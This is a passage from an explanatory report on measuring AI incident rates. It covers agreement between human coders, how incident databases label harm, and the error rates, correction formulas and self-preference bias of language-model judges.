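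A developer could reduce guesswork by requiring staff to give a reason each time they use "undetermined" and to name the evidence that would settle the case. An auditor could then check the reason. If staff had written "no chat log" but the log was on the company's servers, the label would be hard to defend. Staff might learn to paste in a standard excuse, but a sudden rise in one excuse would be worth investigating.

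Managers should not set a target for reducing the catch-all category, since staff could meet it by guessing. Collecting more evidence is a better way to shrink it. The Australian study suggests wider use of psychological autopsies, in which investigators interview relatives and study a dead person's records to judge whether the person meant to die. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be to interview the user or the family and read the full conversation.

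Separate codes for missing evidence, conflicting evidence, poor fit and technical failure would also make the statistical corrections more reliable. Proportional reassignment is reasonable for records that a program skipped during a server fault, because the fault probably had nothing to do with their contents. It is much riskier for logs that a company deleted, since the company may have deleted them because of what they contained. Cases with conflicting evidence should go to another reviewer, and incidents that fit no category should stay out of the specific counts until someone improves the list. Classifiers have to record these differences when they label a case, because a later analyst who sees only "undetermined" cannot recover them.

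## Measuring disagreement between human coders

Two careful people can read the same chat log and disagree about whether AI contributed to the harm. To find out how much a rate depends on who labelled the records, researchers ask two coders to label the same records independently, using the same written rules. The researchers then calculate how often the labels match, usually correcting for matches that would happen by chance.

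### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders read 1,000 conversations with a chatbot. Each flags 50 as incidents, but only 25 of these are the same. The coders agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 95%.

Most of that agreement comes from harmless conversations. If each coder had flagged 5% at random, both would have flagged 0.25% of the conversations and both would have passed over 90.25%, so they would have agreed on 90.5% by luck. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

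kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 95% of cases and each labels 5% of cases as incidents, Cohen's kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both coders would publish an incident rate of 5%, even though each rejects half of the incidents the other records.

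The next table shows four pairs of coders who each read 1,000 conversations and agree on 95% of them. The pair just described is in the second column.

| | Second coder flags nothing | Equal counts, half shared | Second coder has a lower threshold | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder flags | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Second coder flags | 0 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Both flag | 0 | 25 | 50 | 475 |
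| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

If one coder flags 50 of 1,000 records as incidents, a second coder who flags none still agrees with the first on 95% of the records, so raw agreement is a poor measure for rare harms. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is zero for that pair, but it can be high even when two coders report very different rates. Suppose a third coder, with a lower threshold, flags the same 50 records as the first and 50 milder ones. The first coder then reports a rate of 5% and the third 10%, yet their kappa can be higher than that of two coders who report the same rate but disagree about which records are incidents. Anyone using kappa to judge an incident rate therefore also needs to see each coder's own rate.

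### Krippendorff's alpha and its cut-offs

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the pair with equal counts it also gives 0.47, but it can handle more than two coders and missing labels, so it suits projects in which different people label different records.

By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Neither threshold follows from the formula for alpha. The last pair of coders in the table and the pair with equal counts both disagree about 50 conversations, yet the last pair would pass the 0.80 threshold and the other would fall below 0.67. How reliable the coding must be also depends on how the count will be used. An alpha of 0.70 might be enough to show that a harm has tripled, but not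 that it has grown by 5%.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, an October 2026 study of 1,331 child-related incidents, is unusual in this field because it published its agreement figures. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, the main way the system or its use went wrong. The coders also marked cases where a serious outcome was plausible but nobody had confirmed the harm, with a kappa of 0.58.

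Given how common each failure mode was in the full set, an alpha of 0.67 suggests that the two coders chose the same failure mode for about 73% of the 150 incidents and differed on roughly 40. Because the sample is small, the true alpha could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.76.

The researchers call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional, and the marks for plausible harm indicative. The provisional findings include their headline result, that harm to children accompanies misuse and failures of deployment or governance more often than defects in a model. Some parts of this result are more reliable than others, because the coders had most trouble separating categories that the study puts in the same broad family. These were violations of contextual norms (using AI where it breaks expectations about safety or age) and breaches of governance rules, which both count as failures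 of deployment, and improper and malicious use, which both count as misuse.

When coders confuse two categories in the same family, the family's total does not change. Deployment failures account for 779 incidents and technical failures for 196, and the disagreements the researchers name would not narrow that gap. The ranking of categories within the family is less certain. Violations of contextual norms outnumber breaches of governance rules by 398 to 227, so relabelling 86 incidents from the first category to the second would reverse the order. If the coders disagreed as often across the full set as in the sample, they would have disagreed on about 360 incidents.

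### CSET's strict test of AI harm

The think tank CSET also used two coders for each incident when it labelled part of the AI Incident Database. Other staff reviewed the labels, and the team checked a random selection before publication. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work stopped (CSET 2023, project description, later updated).

The coders had to decide whether each incident met a definition of AI harm with four parts, which Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out:

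1. an entity, such as a person, company or place, experienced
2. a harm, or a reasonable probability of one, that
3. has a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The test does not require that harm occurred, but it sets strict requirements for the part AI played. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after maintenance. AI ran the train but did not cause the crash, so the incident fails the third part of the test. A formula that underestimated kidney disease in Black patients fails the fourth part. It may have affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but CSET's definition of AI excludes simple statistical formulas. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona passes, because the car's software had trouble recognising a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

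The AI Incident Database's charts of the results show the number of sectors involved before and after the test, but not the number of incidents that failed.

| Sector | Labels on all coded incidents | Labels on incidents that passed | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
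| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| All sectors, including those not shown | 268 | 174 | 65% |

About a third of the incidents probably failed the test, though this is an estimate because one incident can have several sector labels. Education had almost as many labels as law enforcement before the test but fewer than half as many afterwards, and transport overtook entertainment. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) acknowledges that CSET did not choose its incidents at random, so none of these figures describes the whole database.

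The charts show the final labels but not Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which measure agreement between coders. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for each coder, but *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3* list the same questions and contain no answers. With both coders' answers, anyone could calculate how often they disagreed on each part of the test. Alpha would be the better measure, because Hoffmann and Frase thank five coders by name and only two of them labelled each incident.

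### Why coders disagree

Sometimes the record has too little information for coders to classify an incident. Hoffmann sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents from the database by how the harm came about. In 48, someone had used AI to do harm, but it was impossible to tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. In the study of children, 112 of the 1,331 reports did not support any category for the harm to the individual child.

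Training can teach coders to answer "unclear" instead of guessing, which may raise their agreement, but it cannot supply the missing facts about an incident. Even investigators with full access cannot recover some facts. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be lost or destroyed, and that nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently.

Vague or faulty rules are easier to repair. One question on CSET's list asks whether developers or researchers were testing a system in operational conditions, meaning conditions close to real use. Under the definition beneath it, the answer for a test in controlled conditions is both "yes" and "no", so two careful coders could follow the text and give opposite answers. CSET's coders also had a longer guide, which may have prevented the problem. A pilot round on a few dozen incidents would normally reveal such a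 mistake.

A clear rule can settle a question even when the answer is arbitrary. CSET counts any physical injury as harm, even scraped skin, so its coders don't need to debate how bad an injury must be to count. The AI Incident Database's guide has a similar rule for causation, under which editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without AI. Practice on difficult examples helps coders apply such rules consistently.

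Categories can also overlap. The study of children gives each incident one code for individual harm and one failure mode, although many incidents fit several. A 14-year-old boy who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot died by suicide, and the researchers coded the harm as loss of life, under physical harm. Another team could reasonably have chosen psychological harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure but note that no human had confirmed the alert before police responded. A coder who considered that more important could have chosen inadequate oversight, which would have moved the incident from technical to deployment failures.

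Trainers can teach coders to break such ties the same way, for example by always coding the most severe outcome. The coders would then agree, but the count of psychological harms would still leave out the boy's death. Allowing several codes per incident avoids this, as long as nobody treats the sum of the category counts as the number of incidents.

Coders with different values may disagree even if the facts and rules are clear. Hoffmann and Frase found that CSET's coders were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly. Their example is a camera at a Scottish football club that was supposed to follow the ball but kept following an official's bald head. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say it harmed fans or the official by causing emotional distress.

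Coders who appear to disagree about values can instead be answering different questions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 80* lists viewers of a football match as allegedly harmed, while CSET answered "no" on intangible harm. But CSET's question covered only harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights or democratic norms, so a coder could believe that the viewers suffered and still answer "no".

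Better definitions, more examples and questions about the setting helped CSET's coders agree more often. Paeth and colleagues report that such measures can reduce the variation but not eliminate it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences. If managers instructed all coders to treat a spoiled football broadcast as harmless, the labels would match because the managers had made the value judgement for them.

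### One agreed label or several

In many projects, coders discuss their disagreements until they agree on one label. In the study of children, the researchers did this for the whole set. Discussion corrects oversights, such as a paragraph one coder missed deep in a court complaint. It also gives the public one number, and a regulator comparing two years needs the same definition for both.

The drawback is that an agreed label doesn't show whether the coders agreed immediately or only after a long argument. Suppose the two coders who each flagged 50 conversations discuss their differences, settle on 50 incidents and publish a rate of 5%. Readers cannot tell that the rate would have been 2.5% counting only the conversations both coders had flagged, or 7.5% counting those either had flagged. Maryland's audit of deaths in custody handled this better by letting its pathologists record "no consensus".

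The founders of the AI Incident Database chose not to impose one view. The database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* states that the project does not offer "one canonical source of truth". The database's *List of taxonomies* now has three schemes, each the responsibility of the organisation that contributed it. CSET's scheme covers harm, MIT's covers types of risk, and the third covers technical causes.

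This arrangement preserves less disagreement than it seems to, because the three schemes mostly record different things and so seldom give competing labels for the same thing. If two of CSET's coders disagreed about whether the football viewers were harmed, a label about the camera's technical fault would not show it. Having several schemes also lets a company or campaigner pick the one whose number suits them best, unless they have to choose before seeing the results.

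The scheme for technical causes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, lets coders record doubt within a single set of labels. According to Paeth and colleagues, coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential", give their reasons and save the passage they relied on. A later reviewer can then change a potential cause to a known one, or reject it, without guessing at the coder's reasoning.

Coders should discuss their disagreements, because many come from simple mistakes. But if they still disagree about what counts as harm, forcing them to choose one label adds no information. The published incident rate should then be a range, with a note on which kind of case accounts for the difference between the low and high ends.

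### When coders agree but are wrong

High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 conversations contain harm, but both coders flag only the 50 in which the user states it explicitly. Kappa is 1, even though both coders miss half of the harmful conversations. Two coders who work in the same office, learned from the same examples and read the same news stories are likely to miss the same cases. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, so a second coder would usually have read the same press as the first.

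Methods that increase agreement between coders can also introduce a shared bias. Before judging harm, CSET's coders answered questions about the setting and then assessed whether they could expect harm there. According to the database's charts, AI used for entertainment is less likely to cause physical damage or mislead people. The questions helped the coders agree, but they could also have made both coders quicker to dismiss incidents involving entertainment. Only 54% of the entertainment labels remained after the test, compared with 65% overall. This gap could be due to shared bias or equally to entertainment incidents being less harmful, and the coders' agreement cannot show which.

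A default rule has a similar effect. When it was unclear whether a developer had intended harm or failed to foresee it, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Coders who followed that rule could agree perfectly, but they would all push the doubtful cases toward "unintentional". Hoffmann's finding that most incidents were unintentional therefore rests partly on this assumption, though the assumption probably matters much less for the largest group, the 89 incidents involving AI failures.

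Even separate projects may not be independent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from the same database on 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's. If CSET overlooked a type of harm, MIT could have overlooked it too. MIT did add three categories, including psychological harm, which CSET had not recorded as a separate category. Agreement may also mean something different when the second coder is a language model.

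Coders with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes. A team labelling conversations about self-harm could pair a clinician with someone who has used chatbots for support, and a team labelling incidents from several countries could include people who live there. Their kappa might be lower than that of two colleagues from the same think tank, but their disagreements would better reveal where the team's rules are weak.

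Publishing each coder's original labels alongside the final ones would let outsiders do much of this checking. They could calculate the rate each coder would have reported and see whether one was consistently stricter. They could also separate questions that every coder found difficult from those on which only one coder differed, which may indicate a need for training. If the team also published its coders' professions or countries, outsiders could test whether particular groups tended to see harm where others did not. Coders may reasonably want anonymity when labelling incidents that involve lawsuits or powerful companies. Replacing names with numbers, as the database already does for CSET's coders, would usually be enough.

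## Language models as classifiers of incidents

Language models may be the only affordable way to classify a collection that grows as fast as the OECD's. But a model that misapplies a rule can mislabel every record, not just the share that one human coder would have handled.

### How the MIT AI Incident Tracker works

The tracker takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and labels them by cause, type of risk and severity. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original process:

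1. A program gathers all the raw reports of an incident.
2. Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, summarises the incident, lists the reported harms, and labels the cause and the type of risk.
3. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. It receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong labels.
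4. The program stores a short justification for every label, and a confidence rating that depends on whether the reports contained enough information.

Separating the two requests keeps a dramatic headline from raising the severity rating. But the second request can't correct mistakes made in the first, so if the list of harms leaves out a victim's hospital stay, the rating will be too low. A reviewer can look for such mistakes in the stored justifications, but the model wrote those too, and they may not give the real reasons for its labels.

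Users of the tracker's data must also choose which severity ratings to count. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analysed an export of about 1,500 incidents, reports that each category of harm has three ratings: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the incident information. Users who include the inferred ratings will count more incidents as severe than users who include only the ratings for direct harm.

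In April 2025, Mylius reported that in spot-checks, the AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. A few were much further off, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. The 20% figure no longer describes the tracker, because in June 2025 its makers replaced the 0-to-10 scale with a 1-to-5 scale and reclassified every incident, according to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) update.

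A year later, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a better test. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents from the raw reports, using the same instructions as the model, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each question. The update compared eight models with these agreed labels. It measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, which treats a rating of 2 against 3 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 4.

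Several models agreed with the final severity labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of only 0.31.

The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against the agreed labels but measures the reviewers against each other. Suppose two reviewers answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree on 68% of the questions. If their discussions always produce the right answer, a model that is wrong 32% of the time will also agree with the final labels on 68%, matching the human baseline despite making 60% more mistakes than either reviewer.

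The models did worst at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the final labels less often than they would have by chance. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and propose clarifications to the instructions. With all five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every set of labels. But the test used the same ten incidents that had prompted the changes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study that will hold back some incidents to test this.

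The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer when run three times. Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 69%, yet Haiku was among the three models that agreed most with the humans on severity. A consistent model makes a count easier to reproduce, but it can make the same mistake on every run.

In a note beside the incident records, the tracker's makers now say that its agreement with expert consensus is comparable to that between two experts, and they promise an article (MIT AI Risk Initiative). The main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, lists 1,600 classified incidents and states that a systematic validation study is not yet complete. Both statements can be true, because a pilot with ten incidents isn't a systematic study.

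### Agreement with human coders

Other projects have tested their models on more records. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest blind comparison. It examines how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini extracted the responses from news articles and sorted them into 32 categories. Two people labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

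The table compares this study with three others. Precision is the share of records given a label that really belong under it.

| Study | Model | Had the humans seen the model's labels? | Model and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues, vehicle injuries | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots and self-harm | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No, but one possible leak | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.68 |
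| Popchanovska and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | No | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 | Kappa 0.76 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Claude Opus 5.5 | No, for the company filings | Kappa 0.92 for incidents, 0.89 for filings | One human coder |
| Lambros and Wilson | Vote of three models | Only after giving their own answer | Precision 13–93%, depending on category | One human reviewer |

In the first three rows, the model agrees with the humans more than the humans agree with each other. But these are overall figures, and the model does worse on some individual judgments. The program used by Mengesha and colleagues counts an incident as a vehicle injury only if it establishes that a self-driving vehicle was involved and that the harm in question occurred. On whether the harm occurred, the kappa between model and humans was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between humans.

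The combined result may look better because the program doesn't count an incident as a full match when an answer is "indeterminate". If a human answers "false" on the harm and the model answers "indeterminate", they disagree on that question but agree that the incident isn't a full match. The model can also miss an injury that appears only in the linked articles, because by default it reads only an incident's title, description, and the names of the companies and victims.

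For chatbots, the model did almost as well as the humans at judging the harm (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.87), but less well at judging whether the incident involved the right kind of conversation (0.41 against 0.51). One person and the model agreed perfectly on which incidents were full matches, and no other pair did. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels, so they don't rely on the result. They also ran the model only once, so they don't know how much its answers vary.

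The 0.84 and 0.88 in the study of incident responses cover only the sorting, because the annotators saw the responses GPT-5-mini extracted, not the articles. To test the extraction, Popchanovska and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 375 extracted statements with their sources. It judged 87% to be faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. Such errors matter for incident counts because an allegation can be recorded as fact, as happened in the OECD's entry on Adam Raine.

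Agreement also varied between categories. For protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was 0.17 between the two annotators and 0.21 between the model and one of them. The overall figure is weak evidence about whether a count for one rare category is right.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 9,001 incidents, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a tenth of them again as a check. Over three runs, agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk and 0.66–0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. Both models come from Anthropic and may share much of their training data, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

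In the annual and quarterly company filings, Sonnet rechecked only the passages in which Opus had found an AI risk. This can catch false alarms but not risks that Opus missed. The study found that companies never disclosed the relevant risk for half of the incidents, and that share would be too high if Opus missed many risks. The human coder's blind check of 100 passages suggests that this is not a large problem.

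Lambros and Wilson used models from three different companies, which voted on how to classify each of 6,639 incidents. Precision, the share of incidents placed in a category that belonged there, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. It was only 13% for attacks on vector stores, the databases that some AI systems search for relevant text. The models kept confusing these attacks with neighbouring categories, and voting can't correct an error that most of the models make.

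Their human reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. This procedure catches oversights, but the votes may also have swayed the reviewer. Comparing the reviewer's first and final answers would show how often that could have happened. They separately checked 323 labels by hand, all from software-security databases and none from the 342 AIAAIC Repository incidents, which most resemble those in other AI incident collections.

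In some studies, the humans saw the model's answers from the start. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers recorded whether they agreed with a model's classifications of 100 incidents. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had people review every label a model had given to 200 large companies' statements about AI risks. This was more thorough than checking a sample and probably improved the final data, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because people can more easily accept a plausible wrong answer than come up with it themselves.

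Reviewers may also check some of a model's answers more closely than others. When choosing which company documents to include, Saeri and colleagues read the model's recommended inclusions in full but only scanned its recommended exclusions. They were therefore more likely to overlook a wrongly rejected document than a wrongly accepted one.

### How a good judge produces a wrong count

An LLM judge can agree closely with humans even when its specificity is too low to count rare harms accurately. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 records, including 100 true incidents, and finds 90 of those incidents.

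| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless records flagged | 198 | About 50 |
| Total flagged | 288 | About 140 |
| Kappa between the judge and the truth | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The judge in the right-hand column has a kappa that most researchers would call substantial, but its count is 40% too high.

The choice of test records can hide this problem. The judge with 98% specificity would have a kappa of 0.88 if tested on equal numbers of incidents and harmless records, about the same as in the best studies in the previous table. Yet it nearly triples the count on the full 10,000 records. Mengesha and colleagues and Popchanovska and colleagues both selected their test records partly by the model's labels, so that less common labels would be represented. This is a sensible way to test every label, but the resulting kappas don't apply directly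 to the full databases.

If the judge's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the count. The judge flags some of the true incidents and some of the harmless records, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

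true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge that flagged 288 records, the corrected rate is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%, which matches the true rate.

Researchers have to estimate both error rates from a calibration set of records that people have labelled by hand. For rare harms, the corrected count depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. Estimating specificity at 97.5% instead of 98% lowers the count from 100 to 43. An estimate of 98.5% raises it to 156, and an estimate of 97% makes it negative. A much larger mistake about sensitivity, 80% instead of 90%, raises the count only to 113.

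Most of the hand-labelling should therefore go into harmless records. With 500 of them, the margin of error on a specificity of 98% is about 1.2 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with anything from no incidents to more than 200. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 3,000 harmless records.

The formula also becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge is then barely better than a random guess. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, approaches zero and magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator. If sensitivity plus specificity falls from 1.8 to 1.2, the denominator falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the variance grows sixteenfold, other things being equal.

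The same paper warns against using one set of error rates for different models. Suppose two companies' chatbots both cause harm in 1% of conversations, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the first company's logs and 97% on the second's, perhaps because the second company's users write more violent fiction. An analyst who applies 98% to both will estimate harm rates of 1% for the first and 2.1% for the second, and wrongly rank the second chatbot as more harmful.

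Anyone who publishes a judge's results should therefore give a range. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to choose the calibration set that narrows the interval. The interval has to account for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the observed rate. With millions of conversations, the observed rate will be almost exact, so nearly all the uncertainty will come from the few thousand conversations that people checked.

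### Choosing the model and the prompt

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how far researchers' choice of model and prompt for labelling data can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. Each task had human labels and a set of questions, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They answered every question once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

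The larger models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. These errors occurred with reasonable models and prompts, without any deliberate attempt to skew the results.

A dishonest researcher could distort the results much more by choosing the model and prompt to suit. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Some combination could hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. A developer that wanted to show its chatbot was as safe as a competitor's could try dozens of combinations and publish only the most flattering. Readers would see a reasonable model and prompt and would not know about the other combinations.

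The 31% is probably too high for current models, since the study used older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. But Baumann and colleagues made the tasks easier by removing texts that human annotators disagreed on, and AI incidents include many such cases. None of their tasks involved incident reports, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how much it affects incident rates.

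The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the true result was to the threshold for statistical significance. Near the threshold, error rates approached 70%. Prompt wording explained very little of the variation in errors, and high agreement between human coders did not predict fewer errors by the models.

Those prompts were different wordings of the same request, but a prompt can also change the definition of what is counted. Popchanovska and colleagues' first prompt led the model to include preventive measures and general company policies that had nothing to do with the incident. Their final prompt accepted only steps taken after the incident. Counts of "responses to AI incidents" from the two prompts would have measured different things under the same name.

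The choice of model can matter as much. In MIT's pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of four models that did worse than chance on the EU risk levels, although it is newer than Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using. An operator who upgrades to a newer model without relabelling the old records could create a false trend. MIT relabelled everything when it changed its severity scale in 2025, and it plans to do so again when it adopts its next model.

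Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before starting and report every combination they tried. They also found that false findings were less common with 100 human labels alone (an error rate of around 10%) than with those labels combined with uncorrected labels from a model (30–40%). Statistical corrections also reduced false findings, but led researchers to miss many more real differences.

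The advice about 100 human labels works less well for rare harms. In the example with 10,000 records and 100 true incidents, a random sample of 100 records would contain one incident on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none. Here a model is useful for finding likely incidents, even if people make the final decision.

### Judges that favour their own maker

Language models may be lenient towards text like their own, which is a problem for a developer that uses its own model to look for harm in its chatbot's replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers in a medical evaluation, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on telling the models which answers were theirs.

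*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than expected, while older Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than expected. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

A judge that prefers its own company's models isn't necessarily biased, because a fair judge would also prefer them if they wrote better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) accounts for this by having judges from several families compare the same answers and never letting a judge score its own.

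The evidence closest to incident classification is more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026) tests whether models respond safely to children, so its judges decide whether a reply is acceptable rather than which of two replies is better. It found no strong pattern of judges reporting fewer failures for models from their own family. The choice of judge still mattered, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the least stable results when used alone and agreed least with humans. Judges may rely less on taste when they apply a clear safety rule than when they choose the best medical answer, but one benchmark isn't enough to show this.

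How much a model's preference for text like its own affects an incident count depends on what text it classifies. The OECD's monitor uses OpenAI's models and MIT's tracker has used Anthropic's, but both mostly classify text written by journalists. The preference would have little effect there, although a model could in principle still favour its maker when the text names it. A developer's internal filter classifies the chatbot's replies, so the risk is greater there, and outsiders are least able to check the results.

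Running judges from different companies on the same logs would reveal some of this bias. Suppose an Anthropic judge flags 2% of Claude's replies and 4% of ChatGPT's, while an OpenAI judge flags 4% of Claude's and 2% of ChatGPT's. A difference in overall strictness can't explain that pattern, so at least one judge must be treating the two products differently. Finding out which would require human labels.

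### Machine coding of workplace injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used software to classify injuries for more than a decade. Employers describe each injury in a few short answers, and the Bureau turns these into standard codes. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and broke his right arm. The codes record a janitor, a fracture, an arm, a fall and a floor.

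Staff used to read and code every case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then trained a program on cases that people had already coded, and gradually used it to assign more of the codes, starting with occupations. The table, from the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, shows the share of codes that the program assigned.

| Survey year | Occupation | Type of injury | Part of body | Source of injury | Event |
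|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer*, the Bureau's program for coding workplace injuries is as accurate as trained human coders and sometimes more accurate. The Bureau still kept people involved, and in 2020 they took back a large share of the work, possibly because the pandemic brought many cases unlike those in the training data. AI incidents change much faster than workplace injuries, so a classifier that was accurate on last year's incidents needs regular checks against new human labels.

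The program's task is also easier than an LLM judge's. It codes only injuries that an employer has already decided belong in the log. If it codes a broken arm as a broken wrist, the counts for those two categories change, but the total number of injuries stays the same. MIT's tracker is similar, because it classifies incidents that the AI Incident Database's editors have already accepted. An LLM judge that scans a developer's chat logs has to determine whether there was an incident at all, so its errors change the total.

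The Bureau also had many cases coded by trained staff. The program could learn from these cases, and researchers could test it against them. AI incident researchers have no comparable collection. MIT's pilot produced agreed labels for ten incidents, and the team hopes a larger study would yield enough to train a model specifically for this work.

The Bureau also planned an experiment to test whether showing coders the program's suggested codes would make them more accurate, faster or cheaper. AI developers could run the same experiment by showing all their reviewers the conversation but only half of them the model's label. If the reviewers who saw the label agreed with the model much more often than the others did, their agreement would be poor evidence that the model was right.

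## Checking and correcting a published incident rate

The easiest way to check a published incident rate is to read its documentation. A more thorough check requires access to the records, a second source of incidents, or usage figures.

### Who labelled, and under which rule

An analyst should first find out who assigned the labels, which rule they followed and whether either changed during the period. This takes a few hours and can rule out a comparison. On 16 June 2025, for example, NHTSA changed its threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles, so a total for 2025 combines five and a half months under one rule with six and a half under another.

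According to NHTSA's data page, companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order. The agency's charts used to count crashes of cars equipped with automated driving. They now classify crashes by the system engaged before the crash and leave out reports where that system is unknown.

Documentation doesn't show classifiers' unwritten habits. For instance, someone reading the official guidance would not have learned that Maryland's medical examiners tended to choose "undetermined" for deaths that involved restraint combined with drugs or disease.

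### Re-coding a blind sample

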